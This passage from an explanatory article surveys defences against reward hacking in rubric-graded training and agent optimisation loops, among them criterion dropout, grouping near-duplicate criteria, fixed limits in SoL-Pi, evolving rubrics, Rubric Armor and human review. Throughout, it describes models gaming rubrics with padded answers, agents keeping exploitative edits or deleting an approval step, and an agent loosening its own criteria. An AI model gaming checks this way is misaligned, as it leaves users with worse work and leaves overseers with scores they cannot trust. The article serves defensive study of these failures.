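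Dropout slowed the decline but did not stop it. The largest model's science score fell 21.5 points from its peak without dropout and 16.4 points with half the criteria dropped. Stopping at the peak would have worked better, since the model without dropout had reached 67.5 near step 200. That requires knowing when the peak has arrived, for example from periodic checks by a stronger judge or from the signal that Mahmoud and colleagues found. Dropout does more than delay the same collapse, since the models trained with it stayed ahead in longer runs, over two full passes through the data.

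The extra points came mostly from criteria that require substance. In science, the largest model's success on criteria that call for a comparison rose from 41.9% to 55.9% when half of the criteria were dropped. In medicine, its success on criteria about the context of the question rose from 31.3% to 44.0%. Without dropout, late answers were mostly repeated headings and lists with little in them, and every late science answer hit the length limit.

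The paper's explanation is that dropout makes narrow advantages unreliable. Suppose two answers each beat the average by 20 points on the full rubric, one because of a single 20-point criterion and the other because of ten 2-point criteria. If each criterion has a 50% chance of counting at each step, and points are not rescaled, both leads average 10 points. But the first lead is 20 points on about half of the steps and zero on the rest, while the second usually stays between 7 and 13. Training should therefore reinforce broad improvements more steadily than a trick that satisfies one criterion. The researchers offer this explanation as an intuition, not an established mechanism.

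Dropping criteria at random stops working if the rubric states the same requirement several times. A trick that satisfies three near-copies of a criterion loses all its credit only when all three are dropped, which happens 12.5% of the time if each has a 50% chance. Such copies are common. One medical question in the training data asks at what age children typically get nursemaid's elbow, a minor dislocation. Its 16 criteria, one of which requires the exact phrase "ligament laxity", fall into only five groups of similar wording.

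Dropping similar criteria together did better than dropping them separately in all six combinations of subject and model size, by 0.8 to 2.8 points. The largest gain is doubtful because it comes from the later of two runs for each method, and in the earlier runs dropping criteria separately did better by 1.1 points.

### A larger pool, sampled in part

Random selection works best with a long list. A designer can draw 15 criteria from a list of 30 in about 155 million ways, and each draw still covers much of what a good answer needs. Over many steps, every criterion gets used. A list of five allows only ten draws of three, and each draw leaves out two-fifths of the requirements.

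In medicine, the researchers varied the share of criteria they dropped. Scores matched or exceeded the no-dropout result at 20% to 50% and fell half a point below it at 60%. They suggest that dropping 60% left too few criteria to cover the task. Differences this small could be noise, but the successful settings kept roughly 15 to 24 of about 30 criteria. This supports sampling part of a large pool, but it does not support drawing only three to six criteria at a time. The experiment did not compare pools of different sizes.

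Giving more weight to selected criteria did not work as a substitute. A model trained with POW3R, which emphasises the criteria on which the model's answers differ most, scored 27.0 in medicine, compared with 28.2 for ordinary training. The criteria it emphasises may be the ones the model is starting to learn to exploit.

Randomly sampling criteria would probably give less protection in a keep-or-revert loop than in training. If each round uses a random half of the pool, an edit that exploits one criterion without affecting the others has a 50% chance of being scored on that criterion, and once the loop keeps the edit, it stays. Requiring an edit to win on two separate draws would cut that chance to 25%, while an edit that improves many criteria would usually still pass. The loop would have to score the old and new versions on the same draw each time, because otherwise a version could win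 just because its criteria were easier.

### What other defences can fix

Random selection can't add a criterion that nobody wrote or correct a bias that affects every verdict. A stronger judge helps with the bias, and failure clauses can cover some serious omissions.

| Defence | What it can fix | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| An evaluator that the agent can't edit | Tampering with the score | Outputs that earn a high score honestly but are useless |
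| Fixed limits on secondary measures | Known side effects | Side effects that nobody measures |
| Criteria updated during training | New tricks, as the model develops them | Mistakes by whoever writes the updates |
| Criteria attacked and repaired beforehand | Vague or missing requirements | Tricks that the attacker didn't think of |
| Human review of samples | Anything a careful reader notices | Rare problems, and faults buried in long outputs |

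Only the first nearly solves the problem it addresses, and it takes little effort. But an agent can still make the product worse without altering the evaluator, as Amazon's shrinking clusters showed.

#### Fixed limits

In *SoL-Pi*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) used fixed limits in a search for cheaper ways to run a coding agent. Research agents proposed changes to the harness, the software that gives a model its tools and manages what it reads. Before the search began, the team chose the ability measures, the largest acceptable loss on each, and the cost measures, none of which the agents could change. A proposed change first had to stay within every ability limit, then improve at least one cost measure.

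The search started with 152 ideas and kept four. The researchers then tested the final harness on a hidden benchmark called EdgeBench. If a candidate failed on the hidden tasks, the rules required the researchers to reject it without telling the agents why, so that they could not patch it to pass.

On EdgeBench, the four changes together cut costs by about a third with each of two models. They also lowered the average score from 44.8 to 42.0 with GPT-5.6 Sol and from 44.8 to 42.2 with Claude Opus 5. On a second benchmark, the new harness solved 15 of 63 tasks, compared with 18 before. A difference of three tasks could easily be luck, but performance fell in all three comparisons.

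The limits seem to have prevented a serious loss of ability, although they allowed a small one. With Opus 5, the four changes together scored lower than any one of them alone, so a designer should check the limits again after combining edits that passed separately. A landing-page loop could similarly set a minimum readability level or a maximum loading time. Langfuse's loop could have kept its approval step if a limit had required it.

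#### Criteria that change during training

*Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) adds criteria while a model learns. A second model compares pairs of answers and extracts new criteria from the differences. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct this way and tested it on a fixed set of questions whose rubrics contained none of the new criteria. It did better than versions trained on fixed rubrics written by people or on a judge's overall rating. The fixed test matters because a score on changing criteria can rise or fall just because the criteria got easier or harder. *DR Tulu* (2025) also uses evolving rubrics, to train a model that answers research questions by searching the web and citing what it finds.

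Fan and Yoon's finished rubric helped much less when they used it unchanged from the start, which suggests that revising the rubric along the way matters as well as its final wording. A fixed rubric, however good, has the same weaknesses at every step, so the model can keep exploiting them.

When the criteria change, a keep-or-revert loop has to rescore the current version under the new list before judging the next edit. If the agent that proposes edits can also revise the criteria, it can raise its score by making the criteria easier to meet.

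#### Attacking the criteria first

*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) looks for weaknesses in a rubric before training begins. One model writes an answer that should pass every criterion despite a serious fault. If the answer passes and another judge confirms the fault, a repair step rewrites the rubric. The new version must give the bad answer a lower score and pass a review that checks whether the valid criteria remain. The process runs for up to seven rounds and stops early after three rounds without a change.

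In one example, a rubric checks only whether an answer correctly names the capital of France. An answer that says Paris is the capital but places it in Asia gets full marks, so the repaired rubric also checks the location.

The researchers tested the rubrics on pairs of answers where one was known to be better. Across nine sets, the original rubrics ranked an average of 70.1% of the pairs correctly, and the repaired ones ranked 77.1% correctly. On one group of these sets, the average number of criteria rose only from 4.36 to 4.66, so most of the improvement came from better criteria rather than longer lists. These rubrics were as short as Lehmann recommends, but the experiment did not compare them with long ones.

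Writing out the bad answer mattered. Accuracy reached 71.7% when the attacking model only described possible faults, and 72.8% when it wrote answers that met the criteria without trying to make them bad. So for the landing-page list discussed earlier, it is worth actually trying to write a bad page that passes every check, rather than just imagining one.

The repaired rubrics also gave the best result on 13 of 15 measures in reinforcement learning with three small models, including every measure that corrected for length or style. The margins over the next-best method were mostly small, and the study did not measure gaming directly. A mistake by the judge that confirms the faults could also add a criterion that penalises good answers.

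#### Reading the outputs

People who review a sample of outputs can catch problems that every automatic check misses, because they aren't limited to the rubric's criteria. Reviewers should first judge each output without looking at the rubric, because having a rubric led the judges in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiment to prefer padded answers.

Someone who reads a small sample of pages will probably see the common problems but may miss rare ones. If 20% of the pages contain an invented statistic, a reader who can recognise one has a 96% chance of seeing at least one in a sample of 15. The chance falls to 54% if 5% of the pages contain one, and to 14% if 1% do. Reading the edits the loop kept is often quicker, because there may be only a few dozen and each affects every page. Langfuse's staff found the deleted approval step that way.
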